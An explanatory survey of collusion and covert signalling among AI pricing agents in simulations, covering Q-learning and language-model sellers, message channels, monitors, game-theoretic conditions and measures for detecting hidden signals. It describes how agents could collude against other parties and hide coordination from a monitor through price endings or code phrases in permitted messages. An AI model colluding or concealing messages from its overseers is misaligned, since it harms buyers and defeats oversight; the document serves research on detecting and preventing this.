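# Covert signalling and collusion between agents in multi-agent simulations

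## Message channels, collusion and how they are measured

In a multi-agent simulation, two or more AI agents act in a computer-run environment, and each agent's choices can change what the others know or do. Researchers use these simulations to study markets, auctions, negotiations and team tasks. Agents collude when some of them coordinate for their own gain, against the other parties or the rules of the task. They signal covertly when they pass information through a channel that the designer provided for something else, or in a form that outsiders overlook. The two are linked because agents need information about what the others will do in order to coordinate, and the designer controls only some of the channels that carry it.

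*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses "link" for any channel through which one agent affects another. Messages in ordinary language are links, and so are files that two agents can both read and write. A price that two sellers can both see is also a link, even if the designer didn't think of it as one. A message channel is a route that the designer provides for messages. A covert channel is a route that carries information although the designer provided it for another purpose. The standard example is the last digits of a price.

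Words such as "agree" and "collude" can suggest more than the evidence supports. Reid and colleagues use them to describe patterns of behaviour and their effects, without implying human-like intent, and this meaning is enough to interpret the experiments.

### Two kinds of agent and their memories

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and shifts towards the actions that paid well. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used a simple form of it called Q-learning. Each agent keeps a table with a row for every situation it can meet and a column for every price it can charge. A cell holds an estimate of the total profit, present and future, that follows from charging that price in that situation. After each round the program updates only the cell it has just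 used:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here *s* is the situation, *a* the price charged, *π* the round's profit and *s′* the next situation. The learning rate *α* sets how much weight new experience gets, and *δ*, a number below 1, sets how much future profit counts. The agent picks prices at random at first, then relies increasingly on the table. In the study's basic market, with two sellers and 15 possible prices, the table has 3,375 cells, and the sellers needed hundreds of thousands of rounds before their pricing stabilized.

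Such an agent has two memories. The table summarizes all its past earnings, while the "situation" records the exact prices of the last round or last few rounds. The second memory matters more for collusion. An agent that cannot see past prices cannot treat a rival that undercut it differently from one that did not, so collusion is not feasible, as Calvano and colleagues point out.

A language-model agent is built around a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to produce more text. Surrounding software gives the model instructions, turns its output into actions and feeds back the results, in a repeating loop. The model needs no training in the particular market, and it retains nothing between calls unless the designer arranges it. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, therefore put the market history of the last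 100 rounds into every prompt, along with the "plans and insights" that the same agent had written in the previous round. The designer can thus read, shorten or wipe the agent's working memory between rounds. A Q-learning table is just as open to inspection, but it contains numbers instead of written plans.

### What the designer of a channel decides

Designers of a simulation first decide which agents can message each other. *Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a test environment in which agents can write to one other agent, to a group or to everyone. Messages go onto shared boards, each with its own list of members. A board that every agent can read is a public channel, while one that only two of six agents can read is a private channel.

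Private channels have ordinary uses. If all agents share one board, each has to read conversations that do not concern it, which can make a language model perform worse. A company may also want its agents to confer without other companies seeing. A private channel is therefore not evidence of collusion by itself, but it is a convenient place to look for it. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give two agents in a team a secret board alongside the public one and observe how the team's behaviour changes.

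In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) simulated a metals market with five sellers and five buyers, all of them language-model agents. Each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers, who received it a round later. In comparison runs, the researchers removed this channel. The prompt did not suggest that sellers use the channel to collude, but the researchers expected capable models to take its presence as a nudge to do so. Differences between runs with and without the channel may therefore reflect that nudge as well as the information exchanged.

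In another set of runs, Agrawal and colleagues added a monitor, a language model that read the sellers' messages and scored them from 1 (no collusion) to 4 (high collusion). A score of 4 triggered a permanent limit of five characters per message. This limit prevents sellers from negotiating in full sentences but still lets them signal, because a single character is enough to indicate one of two prices.

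Logging lets researchers reconstruct a run afterwards, while a monitor that reads messages during the run can change the rules before it ends. The designer also decides whether to tell the agents that their messages are logged or monitored. Agrawal and colleagues warned their sellers in the prompt, so their design measures the combined effect of the monitor and the warning.

An agent's memory is also a channel setting. The sellers in the metals market could add one note per round to a permanent store and revise a separate strategy page. If a seller writes an agreement into its notes, the agreement stays in its prompt even after the designer cuts the channel to five characters.

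### Two sellers and three routes to a high price

A small market makes the kinds of collusion easier to tell apart. Sellers A and B meet in round after round. In each round both choose a high or a low price without seeing the other's choice, and earn the following profits:

| | B charges the high price | B charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges the high price** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 2, B earns 14 |
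| **A charges the low price** | A earns 14, B earns 2 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

In a single round, each seller earns more by charging the low price, making 14 instead of 10 if the other charges the high price and 6 instead of 2 if the other charges the low price. Two low prices are therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither seller gains by changing its price alone, and economists treat this as the competitive outcome. A monopolist who owned both shops would charge the high price in each and earn 20 in total instead of 12.

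Suppose first that the designer gives agents A and B a message channel. A writes that it will charge the high price next round if B does the same, B accepts, and both then charge it. This is explicit collusion, an agreement made in messages, and anyone who reads the log will find it.

Without the channel, the sellers can still coordinate if both see the prices of earlier rounds. For example, A charges the high price for three rounds while B still charges the low one. A earns 2 instead of 6 in each of these rounds, so it forgoes 12 in total. B then raises its price too, and from then on each seller responds to any price cut by the other with a few rounds of low prices. Both now earn 10 per round, so A recovers the 12 after three rounds. Coordination that agents reach by observing and responding to each other's actions is called tacit collusion. It lasts only if a seller loses more in the low-price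 rounds that follow a cut than the extra 4 it gains by cutting.

Very small price changes can also serve as signals. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a seller that lowers its asking price by one cent while the market is at a standstill, to show that it is willing to coordinate. The cut has little monetary effect but conveys information, which makes the price a covert channel.

For the third route, suppose that the designer permits only messages about deliveries and has a monitor read them. Both sellers have come to treat some ordinary phrase in a delivery notice as a proposal to charge the high price, but the monitor sees only a delivery notice. The phrase is a hidden signal, and the result is hidden collusion. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024) describes it as two or more agents colluding to communicate in secret, "undetectably to one or several other agents". Steganography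 means hiding a message inside ordinary-looking text or data. Hidden collusion requires more of the agents than the other two kinds, because both sellers must attach the same meaning to the phrase without the monitor learning it.

In the survey *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets*, Ghaemi sorts the research into the same three kinds. They can occur together in one run. For example, sellers may reach an agreement through messages and then enforce it through prices. Closing the message channel would then stop the bargaining but not the enforcement.

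### The profit-gain index

To compare one market with another, researchers need a measure that does not depend on the currency or on the size of the market. The usual one is the profit-gain index:

$$\text{profit-gain index} = \frac{\text{observed profit} - \text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit} - \text{competitive profit}}$$

The index is 0 when the sellers earn what they would under competition and 1 when they earn as much as a monopolist. In the two-seller market, the competitive profit is 6 per seller and the monopoly profit is 10. If the sellers average 9, the index is (9 − 6) / (10 − 6) = 0.75.

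Different histories can produce the same 0.75. The sellers may both have charged the high price in 75 of 100 rounds and the low price in the rest, as they would if a stable understanding broke down now and then. They may also have charged the high price together in only 50 rounds, with one undercutting the other in the remaining 50. A split round brings in 8 per seller on average, so this history also gives 0.75. The index also doesn't show who gained, so *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) reports a figure for each seller next to the joint one. If B undercuts A in every round, B scores 2 and A scores −1, but the joint index is still 0.5.

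Small values also need careful interpretation, because simulated sellers often choose from a fixed list of prices that may not include the exact competitive price. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, sellers who settled on the nearest listed price above the competitive one would score about 0.12, and sellers who settled on the nearest one below it would score about −0.02. Scores also vary by chance, so a single run is weak evidence. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), 100 runs with different random seeds ended with scores from 0.10 to 0.60, with a mean of about 0.30.

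Some studies, such as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), use prices instead of profits in the formula. The two versions give the same scores at the competitive and monopoly levels but different scores in between, so their results cannot be compared directly. With the demand settings of Fish and colleagues, two sellers who both charge a price halfway between those levels score 0.5 on prices and about 0.7 on profits, because profit changes little as the price nears the monopoly level.

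### Why a high price does not prove collusion

Two sellers who set their prices by coin toss would average 8 per round and score 0.5 without coordinating. Learning programs can get a similar result by learning badly. For example, a seller that happened to earn little from its first few low prices, and then stopped trying them, would never discover that it could earn 14 by undercutting.

Calvano and colleagues explain that economists count high prices as collusion only if a scheme of reward and punishment gives each seller a reason to keep its price up. They illustrate the difference with an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learning sellers chose quantities instead of prices and held back output, which raises the price. The sellers held back even more when they had no memory and no regard for the future, although they could then neither punish a rival nor be deterred by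 punishment. That result looks more like a failure to learn than like a cartel. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) records the terms now in use. Collusion is "genuine" if rewards and punishments hold the price up, and "spurious" if the programs have only failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. A researcher can tell the two apart by forcing one seller to cut its price and watching whether the other responds.

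Fish and colleagues use a broader definition, which covers any outcome above the competitive level that learning algorithms produce without human design. This is defensible because buyers pay the same high price whether or not the collusion is spurious, but the remedies differ. Spurious collusion may vanish once the programs explore more. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites an analysis in which Q-learning sellers with enough random exploration did not collude. Calvano and colleagues add that firms would soon discard a program that priced badly but keep one that colluded and earned well. The narrower definition is more useful for deciding which channels to close, because it focuses on what the agents observe and how they respond.

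Collusion can also be hard to distinguish from cooperation that the designer wants. Suppose A and B are two branches of one firm, and the designer scores them on their joint profit. Both should then charge the high price, and A's offer to do so if B does is good teamwork. The log would be identical to the one in the earlier case of explicit collusion.

*Colosseum* includes two messages that show how similar ordinary coordination and collusion can look. Both were posted on a secret board in a simulated classroom where agents divide up chores. In one, an agent with no instruction to collude claims the job of copying posters and suggests that it and its partner avoid duplicate work. In the other, from a run in which the prompt gave the pair a goal of their own, the agent proposes that they keep steering the others towards the posters so that the two can avoid the heavy work. Because both messages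 divide labour between two agents out of the others' sight, Nakamura and colleagues define collusion by its effect on the designer's objective. A coalition, meaning the subset of agents that coordinates, colludes if its choices lower the joint result by at least a set amount compared with normal operation. They also measure the coalition advantage, which is how much less the coalition's members lose, relative to their best available choices, than the other agents do. They found that agents that planned in their messages to collude often then acted as the task required, so a monitor that reads only the messages would report collusion that never affected the result.

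Competition authorities face the same problem with human firms. The OECD's *Information sharing in competition policy* (2026) warns that loose rules on sharing information can help cartels and tacit collusion, while strict ones can discourage legitimate collaboration. For AI agents, *A Survey of Collusion Risk in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* lists distinguishing collusion from legitimate collaboration as one of the field's open research priorities. Simulations have an advantage over real markets because the designer can write down the intended objective before the first round and measure every later choice against it.

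## Theory: what closing a channel can and cannot prevent

If a designer removes the message channel between sellers A and B, they can no longer agree in writing to charge a high price, but they may still charge it. Whether they do depends on what each seller can see of the other, how much it values future profit, and what the two have in common before the first round. Economists worked out much of this for human firms decades before programs set prices, while computer scientists separately studied leaks through unintended channels.

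### When a high price lasts without messages

In the two-seller market, a seller earns 10 per round at two high prices, 6 at two low ones and 14 when it alone charges the low price. Suppose that both follow the same rule: charge the high price until somebody cuts, then charge the low price forever. A seller values a profit one round away at *δ* times the same profit today, where *δ* is the discount factor that also appears in the Q-learning formula. Keeping to the high price is then worth

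$$10 + 10\delta + 10\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{10}{1-\delta}$$

A cut brings in 14 once and 6 in every later round, which is worth

$$14 + 6\delta + 6\delta^2 + \dots = 14 + \frac{6\delta}{1-\delta}$$

Keeping to the high price pays at least as well as cutting when

$$\delta \ge \frac{14-10}{14-6} = 0.5$$

The discount factor *δ* can also represent the chance that another round follows. If a simulation has a 10% chance of stopping after each round, its agents have a *δ* of 0.9, even if they value future profits as much as present ones.

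A seller needs to remember only the previous round to follow the rule. It charges the high price if both sellers did so in that round, and the low price otherwise. Limiting the agents' memory to one round therefore does not remove the threat.

Shorter punishments deter only more patient agents. Each round of low prices costs the cutter 4, the same amount it gained from the cut, so a punishment of *k* rounds deters only if *δ* + *δ*² + … + *δ*ᵏ is at least 1. The discount factor *δ* must be at least 0.54 for a punishment of three rounds and at least 0.62 for two. One round is never enough, because the loss comes after the gain and is therefore discounted.

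Delayed detection makes collusion harder to sustain. If B notices a price cut only after A has been undercutting for *n* rounds, A earns 14 in each of those rounds, and the condition for collusion to last becomes *δ*ⁿ ≥ 0.5. With a delay of five rounds, the discount factor must be at least 0.87. Withholding the price list for five rounds creates this delay only if B cannot detect the cut in some other way. In the simple market B can, because its own profit drops from 10 to 2 at once.

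Both sellers must meet the condition. If A has a discount factor of 0.9 and B has one of 0.4, B cuts its price despite A's patience. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reaches the same conclusion in a more general model, where differences in patience or in access to data leave fewer collusive outcomes stable. In experiments with language-model sellers, unequal patience reduced the markup over the competitive price from 22% to 10%, and unequal access to data reduced it to 7%. A designer may therefore be able to weaken collusion by giving agents different horizons, without changing any channel.

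Patient sellers have many possible stable outcomes. At a discount factor of 0.9, the threat of permanent low prices can support a high price in every round, a high price in every second round, or an uneven arrangement in which A undercuts B in every third round. In the uneven arrangement, A averages 11.3 and B averages 7.3, which is still more than the 6 B would earn after a breakdown. Low prices in every round are also stable, at any discount factor. Game theorists call the general version of this result the folk theorem.

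With so many possibilities, A and B may fail to settle on the same one, or may disagree about which is best. A message can resolve this in one round. Without messages, A has to show what it wants through its prices, which cost it 12 in the earlier example. Closing the channel makes collusion slower and more expensive to start, and may prevent it, but does not affect an arrangement that already exists.

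### What messages add when prices are secret

The threat assumes that a seller can recognize a price cut. Edward Green and Robert Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) models a market where sellers cannot reliably detect cheating. Each firm chooses how much to produce and sees the market price, but not its rivals' output. Demand also fluctuates at random, so a low price may mean either that a rival produced too much or that demand was weak. The firms restrict output until the price falls below a set trigger, compete for a fixed number of periods, and then restrict output again. Weak demand can therefore start a price war even though no firm has cheated. The firms cannot give up these price wars, because without the threat of one, each firm would have a reason to cheat.

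Suppose A and B cannot see each other's prices, only a public sign of weak sales, which appears in 10% of rounds when both charge the high price and in 60% when one of them cuts. Cutting gains a seller 4 but raises the risk of a price war by 50 percentage points, so the war must cost that seller at least 8 to deter the cut. False alarms start such a war in 10% of rounds and cost each seller 0.8 per round on average. Profit falls from 10 to 9.2, for a profit-gain index of 0.80, and the discount factor must now be at least 0.71 for collusion to hold. Hiding prices makes collusion harder and less profitable, but patient sellers still keep most of the gain.

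Messages can support collusion that firms could not sustain without them. Awaya and Krishna (2016), in *On Communication and Collusion*, study firms that see their own sales, which vary by chance, but not their rivals' prices or sales. In the collusive scheme, the firms report their sales to each other after every round. When both charge the agreed price, their sales tend to rise and fall together, so honest reports usually match. A firm that has secretly cut its price can no longer predict what its rival will report, and the mismatch triggers a price war. For a given discount factor, Awaya and Krishna identify conditions under which these reports support near-perfect collusion, while every equilibrium without communication falls short by a definite margin.

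The messages in this scheme are claims about past sales that nobody can check, and they contain no proposal to raise prices. A monitor that searches the log for offers and promises would miss them, although they sustain the cartel. When prices are secret, a designer who wants to prevent collusion has reason to restrict the exchange of sales figures as well as talk about prices.

*Communication and cooperation in repeated games* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019) gives a general limit on what players can achieve without communication when each receives only private, imperfect signals of what the others do. Their average payoffs must be ones from which no player could gain more than *ε* per round by ignoring the arrangement and always playing one fixed action. The number *ε* depends on the discount factor and on how well the players can monitor each other.

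Charging the high price costs A or B 4 per round, whatever the other charges (it earns 10 instead of 14 if the other's price is high, and 2 instead of 6 if it is low). A seller that charges the high price in half of all rounds would therefore gain 2 per round by always charging the low price. In this market the joint profit-gain index equals the average share of high prices, so without messages it cannot exceed *ε*/4, which is 0.25 if monitoring is so poor that *ε* is 1.

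Whether closing a message channel prevents collusion depends heavily on what the sellers can observe. *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly* (Green, Marshall and Marx, 2013) gives examples of markets where firms can reach collusive profits without communicating and others where they would have to communicate.

### When unenforceable talk carries information

Nothing binds A to a promise to charge the high price. In a single-round market, B learns nothing from the promise, because A would make it whichever price it planned to charge. A earns 8 more if B charges the high price, whether A charges the high price (10 instead of 2) or the low one (14 instead of 6). In a long market with a discount factor above 0.5, the same promise can be credible, because A does best to keep it as long as it expects B to keep its own.

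Economists call messages of this kind cheap talk. They cost nothing to send, and no one can verify or enforce them. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, set out the standard model. A sender knows something that a receiver does not, sends a message about it, and the receiver then takes an action that affects both. Applied to the sellers, A might know the strength of demand *θ*, a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, while B has to choose a price level *a*. In the version that Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, works through, the payoffs are

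$$u_B = -(\theta - a)^2, \qquad u_A = -(\theta + b - a)^2$$

B wants its price level to match demand, while A wants B's price level to exceed demand by an amount *b*, the bias. There is always an equilibrium in which A's messages are meaningless and B ignores them. If the bias is zero, there is also one in which A reveals demand exactly. With any positive bias, exact reporting is no longer an equilibrium, because A would exaggerate and B would discount what it read.

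Coarse messages can keep A's reports honest despite its bias. Suppose the bias is 0.1 and A says only whether demand is "weak" (below 0.3) or "strong". B responds with the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. At a demand of exactly 0.3, A would like B to choose 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either response, so A has no reason to prefer one message. A prefers to say "weak" when demand is below 0.3 and "strong" when it is above.

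The number of ranges depends on the bias. A must be indifferent at each boundary, and from this Wolitzky derives *θ*ₙ₊₁ = 2*θ*ₙ − *θ*ₙ₋₁ + 4*b*, so each range is 4*b* wider than the one below it. At most two ranges fit when the bias is 0.1, three when it is 0.05 and seven when it is 0.01. When the bias is 0.25 or more, no information gets through.

This limits what a designer can achieve by shortening messages. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. The report "weak" or "strong" carries 0.88 bits, and with a bias of 0.1 even messages of unlimited length would carry no more, because a short message is enough for everything the agents have reason to tell each other truthfully. A length limit has more effect where the agents' interests coincide, as they do for two sellers that both gain from a lasting high price, because longer messages can then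 add detail.

Talk can be informative even if the sender wants the same thing in every situation. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who wants the buyer to purchase either one. Praising both would be uninformative, but the seller can credibly say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. He cautions that because the seller in such models is indifferent between its messages, a small change in its preferences may destroy the equilibrium.

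### Channels that the designer did not provide

The discussion so far has assumed that closing the message channel stops all messages. Butler Lampson explained in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) why this is hard to guarantee. A customer gives private data to someone else's program and wants to stop it from passing the data to its owner. Blocking files and messages is not enough, because the program can vary how heavily it loads a shared computer, and another program can measure the slowdown. Lampson called this a covert channel. He also pointed out that the owner has to receive a bill for the program's services, and the bill could encode some of the customer's data. Restricting the bill's format would reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but in his view reducing it to zero would take far more drastic measures.

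A price raises the same difficulty as the bill, because buyers have to see it. If a price may end in any number of cents from 00 to 99, the ending can take 100 values and carry up to

$$\log_2 100 \approx 6.64 \text{ bits}$$

A designer who rounds all prices to ten cents leaves 10 possible endings, or 3.32 bits, per price. Agrawal and colleagues set their sellers an emergency limit of five lower-case letters per message, which can carry at most 23.5 bits. The cents of four unrounded prices can carry more than that. These figures are upper limits that assume the other seller sees the exact price and both sellers attach the same meaning to each ending, as bidders in some real auctions did with the last digits of their bids.

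Rounding prices to the nearest ten cents forces an honest seller whose best price is $4.37 to charge $4.40. Averaged over all endings, the shift is 2.5 cents, which hardly matters for a $400 appliance but is 2.5% of the price of a $1 drink. Rounding may also keep prices higher, because the smallest possible undercut becomes ten cents. A seller with a margin of eight cents can't cut its price by that much without losing money, though it could have cut it by one cent to win customers. Sellers can still choose between a high and a low price, and that choice conveys one bit per round, which is all the information that a threat of permanent low prices requires.

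When a monitor reads the permitted messages, agents that want to collude have to hide their plans in messages that look harmless. Gustavus Simmons posed this problem in 1983 as a story about two prisoners who want to plan an escape and a warden who lets them write to each other only if he can read every letter. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* applies the problem to AI agents and distinguishes passive monitors, which only read messages, from active ones, which can also insert their own. Either kind may also have access to the agents' internal state.

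The same work explains why monitoring can give agents a reason to hide collusion. Suppose that A and B each gain 4 per round by colluding, and that the designer fines each of them 5 whenever the monitor catches them. Colluding openly now earns them less than competing, but undetected collusion still earns the full 4. Agents that learn from reward alone would shift towards hiding, even without intending to deceive. But they can't negotiate a code in front of the monitor, so they must already share one or arrive at the same one separately, for example because it stands out to both.

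### How detectable a hidden signal is

Christian Cachin gave the warden's task a mathematical form in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*. Let *P*ₕ(*x*) be the probability that an honest sender produces the message *x*, and *P*ₛ(*x*) the probability that a signalling sender does. The relative entropy measures how far apart the two are:

$$D = \sum_x P_h(x)\,\log_2 \frac{P_h(x)}{P_s(x)}$$

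If *D* is 0, the honest and signalling senders produce each message equally often, and no monitor can tell them apart from the messages alone. If *D* is positive, any monitor that never accuses an honest sender must miss a signalling one with probability at least 2⁻ᴰ.

Suppose an honest seller's prices end in an even digit half the time, and a signalling seller's do so three-quarters of the time. For one price, *D* is 0.21 bits, so the monitor misses the signal with a probability of at least 0.87. Over 20 independent prices, *D* adds up to 4.15 bits, and the minimum probability of a miss falls to 0.06. Actual monitors will miss the signal more often than this minimum, but a small irregularity becomes easier to detect as the log grows.

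By Cachin's measure, a hidden signal can carry less information when honest behaviour is more predictable. If honest sellers end 90% of their prices in 99 cents and the rest in 95, a seller that used all 100 endings would stand out at once. To remain perfectly hidden, it would have to use the same two endings in the same proportions, which carry at most 0.47 bits per price, compared with 6.64 bits for all 100 endings.

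For the wording of language models, nobody has a reliable *P*ₕ. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that collecting a sample of honest text would require knowing beforehand which texts contain no hidden signal. They propose to look at what a message enables its reader to do. The intended receiver and a trusted "sentinel" of similar ability, which does not know the code, both attempt the same task with and without the message. If *I* is the improvement that the message brings to each of them, the steganographic gap is

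$$\Delta = I_{\text{receiver}} - I_{\text{sentinel}}$$

Suppose an ordinary phrase in the delivery notice stands for a proposal to charge the high price. The notice raises B's accuracy in predicting A's next price from 50% to 95%, but raises the sentinel's only from 50% to 55%. The gap between their improvements is 45 − 5 = 40 percentage points. Dividing this by B's improvement gives 40/45 ≈ 0.89, so 89% of the useful information is available only to B.

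Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on single language models that leave reasoning notes for themselves, so the same model was both sender and receiver. In one test, they trained models to track coin flips using code words. The divided gap was 0.92 when the sentinel had learned no code words, 0.29 when it had learned half of them, and about zero when sentinel and receiver were the same model. Because the researchers created the codes themselves, the results show that the measure responds as it should to a known signal, but not how often models develop such signals on their own.

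The result depends on the choice of sentinel and task. In another test, a weaker sentinel gained more from lightly scrambled notes than the receiver did, which made the gap negative. When scrambling affected words but not numbers, the sentinel could still use the notes to solve arithmetic problems but could no longer find remarks about being under evaluation. The same text therefore had almost no gap for the first task and a large gap for the second, so a monitor has to know what kind of hidden information it is looking for.

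A signal that everyone can read produces no gap. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarize loan applications from a biased data set, and it learned to convey the applicant's nationality through a positive or negative tone. An untrained model recognized the tone just as well, so the gap for nationality was zero. In a market, a phrase with an obvious collusive meaning would also score zero, so the measure can supplement an ordinary reading of the log but cannot replace it.

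To calculate the gap, a researcher has to intercept a message, replay it to different readers and score their decisions without real consequences. This is possible in a simulation but usually not in a live market.

### Two sellers that consult the same model

Hidden signals have to travel between agents, but *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) describes how two sellers can reach high prices without communicating. Both sellers ask the same language model for a price and follow its advice. In each round the model is in a high-price mode with probability *θ* and otherwise in a low-price mode, and the mode is shared by both sellers. Each recommendation matches the mode with probability *ρ*, which Cao and Hu call output fidelity. The provider periodically retrains the model on both sellers' results. If high recommendations have earned more on average than low ones, *θ* rises, and otherwise it falls.

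The two-seller market is a rescaled case of their game. If the model starts out undecided, with *θ* at 0.5, a small difference in fidelity reverses the lesson that it draws from the results:

| | Fidelity 0.8 | Fidelity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sellers get the high recommendation | 34% of rounds | 41% of rounds |
| One gets the high, the other the low | 32% of rounds | 18% of rounds |
| Both get the low recommendation | 34% of rounds | 41% of rounds |
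| Average profit after a high recommendation | 7.44 | 8.56 |
| Average profit after a low recommendation | 8.56 | 7.44 |

At the lower fidelity, sellers who get a high recommendation too often face a rival who got a low one. At the higher fidelity, they usually face another high price. With these payoffs, retraining always leads to low prices if fidelity is below 0.854. Above that, the outcome depends on the starting value of *θ*. At a fidelity of 0.9, a model that starts with *θ* below 0.17 drifts to low prices, while one that starts above 0.17 settles at *θ* = 0.83. Sellers then charge the high price about 76% of the time, and the profit-gain index is 0.76.

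Firms want high fidelity so that the same question produces the same answer. Cao and Hu note that firms therefore turn down the randomness in the model's output, which pushes the market towards the region where high prices can persist. Infrequent retraining has a similar effect, because a large batch of results averages out the chance events that might have tipped the model back towards low prices.

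Neither seller punishes the other here, and each could still earn 4 more by ignoring a high recommendation. Retraining does not detect this gain because it compares the average profits of the two recommendations, which credits the high price with a benefit that comes from the rival's matching price. The outcome is not genuine collusion under the definition that requires reward and punishment. A June 2026 revision of the paper, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* (Cao and Hu), instead calls it "supracompetitive pricing", meaning prices above the competitive level. It also names remedies: using different AI providers, adding noise to the recommendations, or having sellers follow them less often.

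The shared mode is the model's weakest assumption. If two separate requests to a language model each drew their own mode, the sellers' prices would be independent, high recommendations would always earn 4 less than low ones, and retraining would lead to low prices at any fidelity. How closely the answers to separate requests are correlated has to be measured. The broader concern does not depend on this mechanism alone, though. In *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, Jo, Wilson and colleagues (2025) also found that consumers are worse off when firms' algorithms make correlated predictions, using a different model in which firms set individual prices for each customer.

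### A definition without secrecy or intent

Whether Cao and Hu's sellers collude depends on the definition of collusion. Foxabbott and colleagues proposed a general definition in 2023, with a weak and a strong form. According to *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), it requires neither a secret agreement nor an intention to collude because the harm is the same whether or not the agents hide what they do, and whether or not an artificial system has intentions at all. A researcher using such a definition can look for collusion in the agents' strategies and payoffs without first finding a message or guessing at a motive.

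The definition applies to partially observable stochastic games, in which agents act over many rounds, each agent sees only part of the situation, and a utility function gives every agent a numerical score for each outcome. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* objects that the definition assumes exact knowledge of every agent's incentives, and raises a similar objection to the Nash equilibrium used in the strong form. The objection is weak for Q-learning sellers, because the designer wrote their reward, but stronger for language-model agents. A prompt may instruct such an agent to maximize profit, but its training has also given it other tendencies, which nobody can write down as a utility function.

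### The assumptions behind each result

Each result holds only under certain conditions, which a simulation can easily break:

| Result | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A threat keeps prices high if the discount factor is at least 0.5 | The agents do not know which round is the last | In a known last round a cut goes unpunished, so both sellers cut; the threat then fails in the round before, and so on back to the start |
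| Sales reports support a cartel with secret prices (Awaya and Krishna) | Sales move together when prices match | Each seller serves its own customers, whose demand is unrelated |
| Biased senders give only coarse reports (Crawford and Sobel) | The receiver allows for the sender's bias and cannot check the message | The receiver believes whatever it reads, or the message contains verifiable data |
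| Two digits carry 6.64 bits | The receiver sees the exact price | The software adds random cents before it displays the price |
| Relative entropy limits detection (Cachin) | Someone knows how honest senders behave | A new model version or prompt changes the ordinary wording |
| A shared model drifts to high prices (Cao and Hu) | The provider retrains the model on the sellers' results | The model stays fixed during the run and keeps whatever tendency it started with |
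| The steganographic gap reveals a hidden signal (Anwar and colleagues) | The message affects decisions within the test | The message pays off only many rounds later |

The results on threats and cheap talk are also limited because they concern equilibria. The discount-factor condition shows that two sellers can sustain a high price without messages, but it doesn't show whether two programs that start by choosing prices at random will ever reach such an equilibrium, or how many rounds they would need.

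## Pricing algorithms that cannot send messages

Economists test whether pricing programs learn to keep prices high on their own by running them in a simulated market, without a message channel, until their prices settle. These prices are usually well above the competitive price. Researchers disagree about whether the programs have learned to collude or have failed to learn to compete.

### How a table of values can hold a threat

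In the two-seller market with a high and a low price, seller A's Q-learning table has a row for each of the four possible pairs of prices in the last round and a column for each of the two prices A can charge now. Calvano and colleagues initially fill the table with the profits a seller would expect if its rival chose prices at random forever. Against such a rival, A earns an average of 6 per round at the high price and 10 at the low price. With a discount factor of 0.95, a steady profit is worth 20 times its amount per round, so every row starts with 120 for the high price and 200 for the low price.

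In each round, A either picks a price at random, which is called exploration, or picks the price with the larger value in the row for the last pair of prices. Suppose that both sellers charged the high price last round and that both now happen to explore the high price again. With a learning rate of 0.15, the update rule changes A's cell from 120 to

$$0.85 \times 120 + 0.15 \times (10 + 0.95 \times 200) = 132$$

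The low price in that row still has a value of 200, so A will choose it whenever it is not exploring. But two sellers that keep charging the low price earn only 6 per round, and as exploration fades, the value of the low price in the "both low" row falls from 200 towards 120. The future after a price cut is then worth less than the table first indicated.

The sellers may eventually learn to charge the high price after both have charged it, and the low price otherwise. The "both high" row then settles at 200 for the high price and 14 + 0.95 × 120 = 128 for the low one. The threat of a price war exists only as the gap between these two numbers. A seller can learn the second number only by trying a price cut, so the dispute is largely about how the programs explore.

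Calvano and colleagues let the probability of a random price fall over time as

$$\varepsilon_t = e^{-\beta t}$$

where *t* counts the rounds and *β* sets the speed of the decline. In the setting that they examine most closely, sellers pick 67% of their prices at random after 100,000 rounds, 14% after 500,000 and 2% after a million.

### What happens after a forced price cut

The market in the study is less stark than the two-price example. Two sellers offer similar products at a unit cost of 1, and customers can also buy neither. Seller 1 sells

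$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

so a seller that raises its price loses customers gradually. The competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.925, which yields 51% more profit. The 15 available prices run from 1.43 to 1.97.

Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, running 1,000 sessions for each. A session ended when neither seller's preferred price in any of the 225 situations had changed for 100,000 rounds. The average profit-gain index was between 0.70 and 0.90 across the combinations and 0.85 in the main one. In 28% of the sessions with the main combination, both sellers charged the same constant price. In 37% they charged different constant prices, and in the rest their prices moved in cycles.

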